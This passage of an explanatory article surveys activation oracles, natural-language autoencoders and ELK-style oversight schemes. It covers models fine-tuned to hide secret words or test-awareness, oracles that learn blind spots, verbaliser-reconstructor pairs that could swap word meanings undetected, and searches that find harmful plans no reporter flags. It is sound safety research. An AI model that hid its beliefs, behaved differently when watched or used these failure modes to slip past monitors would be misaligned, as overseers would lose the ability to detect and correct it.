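1. Copy the target and attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Training will change only the adapter.
2. Run the target on a piece of text and save its activations at one layer. This gives one list of numbers, or vector, for each token.
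3. Write a separate prompt for the copy. It contains the layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this statement true?"
4. While the copy processes this prompt, add one saved vector to its own activations at each placeholder.
5. Compare the copy's answer with the correct one, and adjust the adapter to make the correct answer more likely.

If *h* is the copy's own activation at a placeholder and *v* is the saved vector, the fourth step replaces *h* with

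*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

where the bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its size.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a film review was positive, and 64,000 were about the target's system prompt. The correct answers came from the texts or from existing labels, so nobody had to interpret an activation to produce them. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only about ten hours on a single AI chip.

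It also brings back the problem that the SmartVault's two reporters score equally well in training. An oracle could score well by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that text, without reporting anything about how the target interpreted it.

The trained oracle is a separate model with the full reasoning ability of a chatbot, and like any fine-tuned copy, it can answer from its own knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues also used it on fine-tuned versions of the target, which had learned things the oracle had not.

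### Secrets that oracles have recovered

Most of the tests used models that keep secrets. One group of 20 models gives hints about a secret word without writing it. Others act on the user's gender but deny knowing it, and others follow a coded instruction but refuse to reveal it. The oracle read activations from a conversation in which the target did not reveal its secret, then answered a single question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

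| Task | Oracle | Best earlier method that reads activations |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word | 21% | 4% |
| Recover the hidden instruction | 59% | 52% |

The oracle also identified the user's gender 97% of the time. On two of the three tasks, it did at least as well as the best method that only converses with the target. On the other task, it did worse than a method from earlier research that has the target complete a user's message beginning with words like "The secret is".

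In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the oracle the difference. The prompt was only a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Even so, the oracle's descriptions helped an auditing agent identify the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as the best existing technique did.

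These are real successes. No oracle could have found the secret words by reconstructing the conversation, because the words exist only in the targets' weights. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong. They never trained the oracles to express uncertainty, so an oracle gives an answer even when it has little evidence. Its answers also don't reveal how it reached them. The targets differed from ordinary models in only one or two ways, whereas commercial training changes a model in many ways.

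When the target model has nothing to hide, an oracle may work no better than questioning the model directly. As an informal check, Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen to describe the film *Her* and found three errors among the 14 details it gave. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of them were errors. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own claims worked about as well. This is only one example, but the researchers saw no clear advantage in using the oracle this way and didn't pursue it.

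### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

An oracle can answer correctly without using anything the target worked out. Activations contain much of the text the target has just read, so an oracle may be able to recover that text and answer from its own knowledge. Researchers call this *text inversion*. In the SmartVault example, an oracle that recovered the footage and answered from its own knowledge would be a human simulator.

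*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a control for this. "Privileged" information is information about the target that a reader can't get from the target's input. The researchers gave a reader the original text instead of the activations and compared the results:

gain from activations = accuracy with activations − accuracy with the text alone

On some tasks earlier researchers used to evaluate such readers, the activations seemed to add nothing. A high score on those tasks is therefore no evidence that a reader has learned anything about the target. The readers may still have used the activations, because they might reach the same answer with or without them.

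A better task needs facts that are in the model but not in the text. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people and gave them prompts containing only a person's name. The readers then had to report facts such as the person's favourite food. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the readers did only slightly better than chance, a difference that was not statistically significant.

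Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt this test with 100 invented people and shuffled the facts so the names would give no clue. Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy, eat jollof rice and follow cricket. An oracle that relied on its own knowledge of names would probably guess Egypt. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. At least some of their answers must therefore have come from the activations.

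But the open models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly, and their oracles missed most of what these targets would have said. The targets' knowledge may have been hard to read because it was fragile. When the researchers asked the same questions in yes-or-no form, the targets' accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than their targets on the yes-or-no questions, perhaps because they could use information that the targets struggled to use.

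The owner of the SmartVault might welcome an oracle that extracts more information from the predictor's state than the predictor uses. But the oracle's answers would be a poor guide to what the predictor will do, because they could rely on facts that don't affect its behavior.

### Whether an oracle knows when it is right

An oracle that is right a fifth of the time could still be useful if a confidence estimate identified which answers were right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence, using the secret-word task and four oracles, with 6,000 answers for each combination of oracle and method.

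A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure how far a score falls short of this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The simplest method is to ask the oracle how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100. The oracle for Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only 21.7% of cases, so its calibration error was 1 − 0.217 = 0.783.

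Two other methods measure confidence from the oracle's behaviour. In the *agreement* method, researchers ask the same question 20 times with some randomness and use the fraction of responses that give the most common answer as the confidence. In *forced choice*, they give the oracle 20 candidate words, one of them correct, and calculate the probability it assigns to each. The AUROC columns below show how well each score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

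| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracle's stated confidence was useless, and for Qwen3.6-27B it was higher on average when the answer was wrong. The researchers learned a lot more from measuring the oracle's behaviour than from asking how confident it was.

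Forced choice also showed that an oracle can contain an answer it doesn't write. Most of the wrong answers in free text named none of the candidates. Instead, the oracle wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. On these samples, forced choice found the right word in a third to a half of cases. No one had trained the oracle to conceal the word, and Torrielli and colleagues offer the innocent explanation that generic words compete with the right answer for probability when the oracle can write anything.

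Forced choice suits the SmartVault because an owner who asks whether the diamond is on its pedestal can list the possible answers. But a human simulator would also be confident. If the camera were hacked and the owner asked 20 times whether the diamond was there, the simulator might answer "yes" every time, and its record on checkable questions would justify 100% confidence. Good calibration on those questions carries over to others only if the oracle answers both in the same way.

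Known answers also help researchers set up an oracle. For three of the four oracles, Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best accuracy. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% for activations taken halfway through the target's layers and 41% for those taken three-quarters of the way through. An auditor without known answers could choose the wrong layer without noticing.

Torrielli and colleagues regard auditing with neither known answers nor a list of candidates as the hardest and most important case, because nobody looking for a hidden objective knows it in advance. They also cite Jakkli and colleagues (2026), who tested oracles on safety tasks and found that about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

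### A word that an oracle learns to ignore

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes an experiment in which training an oracle on the model it would inspect gave worse results, even though this seems a sensible way to get the oracle used to that model's activations. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles on the same questions and answers, changing only which model supplied the activations.

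| Where the training activations came from | Exact word recovered | Word or a close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| The model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models that gave hints about their word and were fine-tuned without ordinary conversations. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse all questions about the word, and the differences were smaller.

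The blind spot was specific to one word. The researchers also made a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", and both words could be read from its activations. Given those activations, an oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while an oracle trained on a model hiding "moon" did the opposite.

Probes could also still find the information inside the oracle. Switching off the oracle's adapter in layers 18 to 23 restored more of the right word's probability than switching it off in other layers. Training seems to have changed how the oracle turned what it had read into an answer.

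A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to treat the hidden word as background, because the word left a trace in all the training activations but was never the answer to a training question. This would be troubling for audits, because a goal that a model pursues in every situation would also leave a trace in all its activations. In this experiment, developers could avoid the problem by training the oracle on the original model, which had no secret. They could not do this if the model acquired its goal before anyone thought of training an oracle.

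The fine-tuned oracles were often confident in their wrong answers, so repeating the question might not reveal the mistake. The experiment covers only five words and one small model. Ordinary training was enough to create the blind spot, and nothing suggests the oracle was trying to deceive anyone.

### A suspicion that changes from one conversation to the next

An oracle's answer about a secret word is easy to grade because the model hides the same word in every conversation. An answer about what the model believes about its present situation is harder to grade because that belief can change from one prompt to the next. The model may recognise one prompt as a test and take the next for a real request, and if it doesn't write this down, researchers have nothing to compare the oracle's answer with.

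Developers care whether a model believes it is being tested because it may behave better when it does. The model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to this belief. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models after a conversation whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, recognised 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

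Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found a way to label a model's unstated belief that it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. The training material included about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that behave this way.

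The symbol seems to follow the belief fairly well. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers, rising to 94% when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation and falling to zero when the prompt described it as not one. But it rarely appeared on tasks where the model used software tools, regardless of the system prompt.

The researchers then gave an oracle activations from before the symbol appeared and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They had trained the oracle only on the original Qwen model, so it couldn't have learned what the symbol meant. Across four benchmarks, its median AUROC was 0.632. An untrained copy reached 0.580, so the training added little. Linear probes reached 0.661, and a method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.717, but no method was reliable on all four benchmarks.

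The oracle's 0.632 may overstate its ability, because it is the best result from 18 combinations of layer and question format. The test may also have been unfair to the oracle. Donnelly and colleagues got their best results from activations just before the model began to reason, when it may not yet have formed the belief that the symbol later expressed. The oracle would then have had to predict a conclusion the model hadn't reached, and an honest reader could fail at that.

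A reader could also succeed for the wrong reason. In one benchmark, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A reader that recovered only that word would have scored very well.

### Scoring a description by what it can rebuild

The oracles above learned from questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers to questions about a model's private beliefs. Some researchers therefore train readers with a signal that doesn't depend on human answers.

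Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a description *z* in English. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If *R*(*z*) is its attempt, training minimises

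loss = E[‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²]

The researchers convert this into a score, the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − loss / E[‖*h* − *h̄*‖²]

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. So the researchers first fine-tune both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text that the target has just read. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A plain summary of the text is therefore enough to get about half of the final score.

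*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses prediction instead of reconstruction. An encoder compresses a model's activations into a small set of active concepts, and a decoder has to use those concepts to predict the text that follows. The training text comes from ordinary web pages, so no one has to label anything.

Neither signal depends on what a person believes about the vault, which is an advantage over human labels. If the predictor represents a trick with transistors that no human understands, a description of the trick could still help a reconstructor rebuild the activations. But the two signals would differ greatly in the case of the hacked camera.

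| Description of the hacked-camera world | Score for predicting the footage | Score for rebuilding the activations |
|---|---|---|
| "A thief took the diamond, and the camera shows a false picture of it" | High | High |
| "The diamond is on its pedestal" | High | Lower, if the reconstructor uses the claim |
| "The camera will show a diamond" | High | Slightly lower, because the theft is missing |

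Scoring descriptions by how well they predict the video still leaves all three tied, because they lead to the same footage. It also doesn't reward the copy for mentioning a forced door that has no effect on the video. Scoring descriptions by how well they help reconstruct the predictor's activations can break the tie, because the activations represent the theft.

### False statements that a good score lets through

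A high reconstruction score proves that the description as a whole contains a lot of information about the activation, at least for that reconstructor, but not that each sentence is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser made false claims about the target's text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training even as the score rose and the descriptions became more informative.

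Some false claims persist because the reconstructor doesn't use them. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the results for individual passages were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any particular claim.

Other false claims may help the reconstruction. When the target read a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. The source was about the right dynasty, so naming it could guide the reconstructor towards the right activation. Deleting false claims that were related to the text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. In the SmartVault, the description "the guard hid the diamond" might therefore score quite well even when a thief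 had hidden it.

Leaving something out can have little effect on a description's score. If the theft accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the predictor's activations, a description that omits it would lose at most about 0.001 of its score, and could easily make up the loss by describing the room's lighting more accurately.

The two copies could also develop a code. Let π be a rule that swaps "safe" and "stolen" wherever they occur. If the verbaliser applies this rule to every description and the reconstructor undoes it, the loss doesn't change:

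‖*h* − *R*(π⁻¹(π(*z*)))‖² = ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Reconstruction alone therefore can't favour the ordinary meaning of a word over its opposite. The initial training on summaries favours the ordinary meaning, as does a penalty that discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by shuffling, paraphrasing and translating the descriptions, and found that the score fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that rely on exact wording or word order. These tests wouldn't detect swapped meanings, because if "the diamond is safe" were used to mean the opposite, its French translation would be too.

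Editing a description is a better test of its meaning. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description, and everything related to it, to a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's line changed as intended, often ending in "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The words evidently meant roughly what they seemed to mean. But this test can't check beliefs that don't produce visible behaviour, which are the ones that most worry the vault's owner.

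The same descriptions often mention that Claude suspects it is being tested when its answer doesn't say so. The researchers couldn't check any single case, so they checked whether the descriptions changed as expected across many conversations. The descriptions mentioned tests more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers rewrote an evaluation to be more realistic. In ordinary coding sessions, the descriptions flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

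That is a low rate of false alarms, considering that the researchers read descriptions at 50 points in each transcript and flagged it if any one of them mentioned a test. If 1% of descriptions had raised a false alarm independently, they would have flagged

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of transcripts. These results are more encouraging than those of Donnelly and colleagues, but they answer an easier question. A reader can detect that one group of conversations arouses more suspicion than another and still be wrong about many individual conversations.

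Training by reconstruction also does little to teach the reader to draw its own conclusions. The predictor's activations represent the opened lock and the crooked door, but not the conclusion that someone forced the door, so adding that conclusion wouldn't help to reconstruct the activations. Even a perfectly trained reader would translate the activations without reporting the knowledge implicit in them.

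### Readers as production monitors

Anthropic uses such readers despite their errors, partly because monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey judges the tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

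Descriptions of a model's activations can be useful as leads to check against other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and descriptions of its activations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Researchers then searched the training data and confirmed this lead when they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

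In this role, a false description wastes investigators' time, but they can discover the mistake when they look for other evidence. They are less likely to discover a mistake when the description mentions nothing suspicious, because they have no reason to look further. An oracle that had learned to ignore the word "leaf" would falsely reassure them in this way.

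## A chain of overseers, each checked by another

A second reader, trained to inspect the oracle, might notice the oracle's blind spot for the word "leaf". But the second reader could also have a blind spot, so a third would have to inspect it. Proposals for such chains are attempts to keep the checking from going on forever while accepting the premises of the regress argument.

### A measure that falls

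The chain of checks ends if some measure falls at every step until people can check the remaining case themselves. The measure might be the reporter's size, the amount of computation or the difficulty of the question.

Suppose the predictor has a trillion parameters and each reporter is a tenth the size of the model it reads. The first reporter has 100 billion parameters, the second has 10 billion, and the ninth has 1,000, few enough for a patient engineer to go through one by one. If each reporter is honest with probability 99%, independently of the others, the whole chain is honest with probability

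0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91

The measure also has to fall quickly. If each reporter were only 1% smaller than the last, the chain would need about 2,060 steps to reach 1,000 parameters, and the chance that every reporter was honest would be about one in a billion.

If each of the nine reporters really is honest 99% of the time, the chain is at least 91% reliable even if their failures are related, because nine failure rates of 1% add up to only 9%. But developers would probably train all nine by the same method and measure their honesty on questions people can answer. Suppose someone tampers with the camera in 1% of cases, and the method fails in exactly those cases. Each reporter would still be honest 99% of the time, but all nine would fail whenever there was tampering to report.

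Shrinking the reporter may also fail, because one a tenth the size of the model may be too small to translate the model's concepts. More generally, a weaker checker may not be able to vouch for a stronger model, because the checker has to know what the model knows.

### Informed oversight

Christiano described this in 2016 as the *informed oversight problem*. In a common illustration, people ask an AI agent for an original painting. They can't tell from the painting alone whether the agent copied it from a picture they have never seen. The agent needs to know only one picture to plagiarize, but an overseer who sees only the result may have to compare the painting with millions of others.

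Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article from an online reference site, describes a strong agent B that wants to maximise some quantity *U* and oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an action *y* and receives a reward *B(y)*. The arrangement works if *B(y)* is an efficient estimate of *U(y)* relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't predict B's mistakes:

E_A[*B(y)*] = E_A[*U(y)*] for every action *y*

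Here E_A is the average that A expects. When the two sides are equal, the action that A expects to earn the most reward is also the one it expects to be best by B's standards.

B can be smarter than A and still fail this test. Suppose a modest original painting is worth 6 to B, a brilliant original is worth 10 and a copy is worth nothing. If A submits a brilliant copy and B thinks there is a 20% chance that A copied it, B gives a reward of 0.8 × 10 = 8. A knows the painting is a worthless copy, but earns more for it than for a modest original. An overseer that knows more than the agent at the start can also lose this advantage once the agent starts drawing its own conclusions.

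One remedy in *Informed oversight* is to let B see A's thought processes, so that B can use everything A knows. B must then understand something about how A works. If A looks pictures up in a database, B can read the log, but if A has memorised them in its weights, B needs a way to read a neural network. The overseer therefore needs a reporter of A's knowledge, even though the overseer was supposed to make that reporter trustworthy.

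Christiano has also suggested rewarding the agent for explaining itself. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers an agent whose reward is the overseer's rating of its action plus a score for how informative its explanation is. These two parts conflict when a good explanation lowers the rating. For example, if a full explanation earns 1 point, the agent could get 7 points in total for a modest original that it explains, 1 for a copy that it admits to and 8 for a copy that it says nothing about. OpenAI's confession training avoids this conflict by keeping the two rewards separate, but it still needs a judge that can recognise a true explanation.

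### Building up from a person

*Iterated amplification*, another of Christiano's proposals, tries to keep the overseer better informed than the agent by building both up together.

1. A person answers questions, and developers train a model to answer them in the same way.
2. The person takes on harder questions with the help of many copies of this model, splitting each question into parts and combining the answers.
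3. Developers train a second model on this team's answers.
4. The person then works with copies of the second model, and the process repeats.

The argument for trusting the result is an induction that starts with a person whom everyone already trusts. Christiano and colleagues describe alignment in such schemes as an "inductive invariant", a property that each round must pass on to the next. For honesty to be passed on, a person working with honest assistants must produce honest answers, and training on those answers must produce an honest model.

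The first requirement can fail even if every assistant is honest, because evidence spread across thousands of innocent-looking facts may not be visible in any one part. The second raises the same problem as the SmartVault's two reporters, since a new model could learn to say whatever the team would believe and still match the team's answers perfectly. The team therefore needs informed oversight in every round, meaning it has to know everything relevant that the new model knows.

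In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what such a team would need. A system is "ascription universal" if, roughly, it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Suppose an agent chooses one plan over another because a universal team rates it higher. The team knows everything the agent knows about the plans, so the agent has no private reason to think the rating is mistaken. Whether large enough teams of people could reach this standard depends on whether some kinds of reasoning work but are beyond human understanding.

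This scheme makes the questions easier with each round of splitting. If people can always split a question into ten equal parts, nine rounds turn a question that would take one person a billion minutes, or about 1,900 years, into a billion one-minute questions. If people got 1% of these wrong, ten million answers would be mistakes. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about 300,000 if their mistakes were independent, but it would not correct a mistake that everyone makes, such as trusting a hacked camera.

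Some critics doubt the base case too. The person may be trustworthy, but the first model comes from gradient descent and may imitate the person well without sharing the person's aims. That model then helps to train every later one. Training can also exploit a team's weaknesses even when no model intends to. If a model's odd line of thought happens to cause a flaw in the team's judgement, training will reward the model for thinking that way. Developers could keep every earlier version of the model, have the team check them all for signs of this, and retrain from just before the problem began. This works only if the problem develops gradually enough to leave signs that the team can recognise.

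### When explaining costs more than learning

Christiano and colleagues raise an objection that applies even if amplification works as intended. They assume for the sake of argument that AI assistants honestly help people do science, in a broad sense that includes reading, experimenting and weighing arguments.

But the predictor acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, and nothing guarantees that people can gain the same knowledge with a similar amount of computation. The researchers compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does, which could plausibly take far more computation to train. Suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, that developers have 10 more available for honesty, and that bringing people up to the predictor's level would take 1,000. The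 developers would have to stop before people reached that level. A reporter that imitated the best-informed people possible within that limit would make no mistakes that anyone could find, but it would miss any tampering that relied on knowledge only the predictor had.

This objection raises a possibility, and nobody has measured the resources involved. Someone could still defeat it by showing that people can learn, with reasonable resources, anything that gradient descent can learn, but nobody has.

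*Imitative generalization* tries to get around the cost by using gradient descent to search for something that people can use. It looks through possible changes to a person's picture of the world and, for each change, estimates how well the person would predict the data after adopting it. If *z* is the change, the search looks for the largest value of

log *p*(data | a person who has adopted *z*) + log *p*(*z*)

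where *p(z)* is how plausible people found the change to begin with. People would adopt the winning change and use it to run the vault and label what happened.

Christiano and colleagues fear that the best change to an AI could discard ideas such as "diamond" and "robber" altogether or, perhaps worse, keep the words and change what they stand for. They compare this to aliens giving us the computer code that runs our universe. Discovering that code through science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts correspond to tables and people might take only a few, and the right answer might be obvious once someone found it. To train a reporter, though, developers would have to say what makes a correspondence right, which is the problem they started with.

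### A model inside the predictor

The regress can also occur inside the predictor. Once the predictor has inferred what is in the vault, it may train a small model to simulate how those objects interact, because this is faster than reasoning about each one. Christiano and colleagues point out that the small model may then have latent knowledge too. It may also represent the world differently each time, in which case the reporter can't use a translation it learned in advance and has to train a new inner reporter for every input. The extra computation might be small, since the predictor is already training a model for every input.

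A good reporter would train its inner reporter with whatever method the developers had used to solve ELK. The researchers worry about a "meta-human-simulator", which would instead use ordinary gradient descent to train an inner reporter that answers as a human would. It would do as well as the good reporter on questions people can check. The developers chose a more careful method because they wanted the truth, but training only for low loss would not favor a reporter that does the same.

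Imitative generalization might help here. Developers would train a system to find the inner learning process and describe it to people, who would apply their ELK method to it directly. The outer reporter would then learn from the answers. The researchers hope a system can learn to find the inner process more easily than it can learn to train a good reporter for it, because training the reporter also requires finding the process.

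Alternatively, developers could ask for a *certificate*, which is evidence that an answer is good. If they trust their reporter because it is the fastest function that answers a wide range of questions well, they might ask the model to show that its inner reporter is the fastest such function for the inner model. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but see huge uncertainties. Part of such a certificate would be hard to verify. Developers can test whether a function answers well by asking it questions, but showing that no faster function exists could require an enormous search.

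The remaining option is to do nothing and hope that a good solution for the outer reporter carries over to the inner one. If training favours reporters that use only the early parts of the predictor's computation, the inner reporter may come to use only the early parts of the inner model's computation. The researchers don't find this especially likely for any rule they have considered. Finding an inner reporter takes far more computation than using it, so a penalty on total computation would mostly affect the search.

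Their second case is a predictor that plans how to think, for example by using an inner model to decide which calculations to write on a scratchpad. The same three responses apply, but doing nothing looks worse, because a model this capable can probably tell whether a question could have come up in training and may answer differently when it couldn't. The predictor may also use the scratchpad to run a program that builds up knowledge of its own, and the researchers admit that this turns one ELK problem into two smaller ones.

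Whether this is progress depends on how fast the problems shrink. In the earlier chain, each model is a tenth the size of the one before. If every model contains two places where knowledge can be hidden, and each place needs its own reporter, nine steps require 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,022 reporters instead of nine. If each reporter is honest with probability 99%, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them are honest falls from 91% to about one in 29,000.

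The regress of models inside models can't go on forever, because each inner model uses part of the outer one's computation. That argument doesn't cover a predictor that designs a new kind of AI and runs it on an outside machine. Christiano and colleagues would leave this case to future people and AI systems, provided that the systems are motivated to keep their own inventions safe. They think imitative generalization would clearly meet that condition, but they are less sure about the other two responses. They also don't know how much of the remaining problem consists of the translation difficulties that fill most of their report, which could be 50% of it or 5%.

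### Questions that lead to further questions

Another regress consists of questions instead of reporters. It starts from the predictors mentioned earlier that would mislead even a direct translator. A plan might permanently feed every sensor the data it would have recorded if nothing had happened. The predictor would then no longer need to track the real diamond, since nothing that happened to it would affect the footage. It could use the same part of its model to track the diamond on the screen. If the owner asked about the diamond, a reporter that translated that model perfectly would answer that the diamond is in the vault.

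The owner could ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must know the answer, because its shortcut is safe only if the tampering never ends. But another plan might build a new AI, smarter than the predictor, that will keep the footage normal by means the predictor can't foresee. The predictor can still expect normal footage, just as a chess player facing Magnus Carlsen can be fairly sure of losing without being able to guess his next move. Because the predictor may never work out whether there will be tampering, the owner has to ask whether the plan builds an AI that *could* tamper. Each question is more general than the last, and nothing guarantees that the series will end.

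The main reply to this argument was that the guarantee ELK asks for covers only what a system knows. If no part of the system knows where the diamond went, no part can hide it or use that knowledge to carry out a betrayal. The critic answered that the planner, the part that chooses the plan, might know something the predictor does not. That would be a danger in a system with a separate planner, just as a painter knows about a copy that the buyer can't detect. The respondent had in mind a different design, where prediction, planning and reporting are small heads on a shared trunk and the reporter may also read the planner's activations. The critic then accepted that the examples don't apply to this design, and recast the argument as a reason ELK is hard without access to the planner.

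That narrows the regress, but it doesn't help the owner find the diamond. In the simplest SmartVault, the planner only searches through many plans and has no information about the diamond that the predictor lacks, so full access to the planner would reveal nothing more. The honest answer would be that the system no longer tracks the diamond. An owner could reasonably reject any plan that leads to this answer, as long as the reporter can distinguish the real diamond from the one on the screen.

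### Narrow reporters and varied reporters

Developers could also build less than a complete chain. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest starting with a reporter that answers a single question. If developers came to trust it, they could train a general reporter that has to agree with it.

Suppose a trusted narrow reporter can correctly report whether the diamond is on its pedestal, even when the camera has been hacked. Developers could then add hacked-camera cases to the training data with correct labels, which no human observer could supply. If 100 of 10,000 training cases were of this kind, a human simulator would get all 100 wrong, while a direct translator would get them right. The chain of checks would end at the narrow reporter. A bad general reporter could still adapt by translating honestly for this one question and simulating a human for all the others, so developers would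 need trusted reporters for enough different questions to make honest translation the simpler strategy. They would also need a reason to trust the narrow reporters, and even a single question can be hard to translate.

The varied set of reporters that Christiano and colleagues would use in practice, heeding any alarm, also asks for less. A chain fails if one link is dishonest, whereas a set works if one member reports the tampering, and it needn't be the same member each time. If ten reporters each catch half of all tampering, independently of one another, the chance that at least one catches a given case is

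1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

The price is false alarms. If each reporter wrongly objects to 1% of harmless plans, the set will reject up to 10% of them.

Unlike the chain, the set depends heavily on its reporters being independent of one another. Ten reporters trained on the same mistaken labels may catch no more than one would. The researchers would therefore vary the network designs and training methods, and use labels from different people who are likely to make different mistakes. Some reporters would learn from a small dataset prepared with extreme care, and others from data the predictor had never seen, so that it couldn't reliably infer what its evaluators could detect. Without such a set, the researchers would probably recommend a much more cautious approach. Even with one, they expect that these methods would almost certainly break down for large enough models that train or run other models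 inside themselves.

The vault's search procedure makes the set of reporters less reliable than the 99.9% suggests. With ten independent reporters, about one harmful plan in 1,000 would raise no alarm. A search through a million harmful plans would find nearly 1,000 of these and could choose the one with the best footage.
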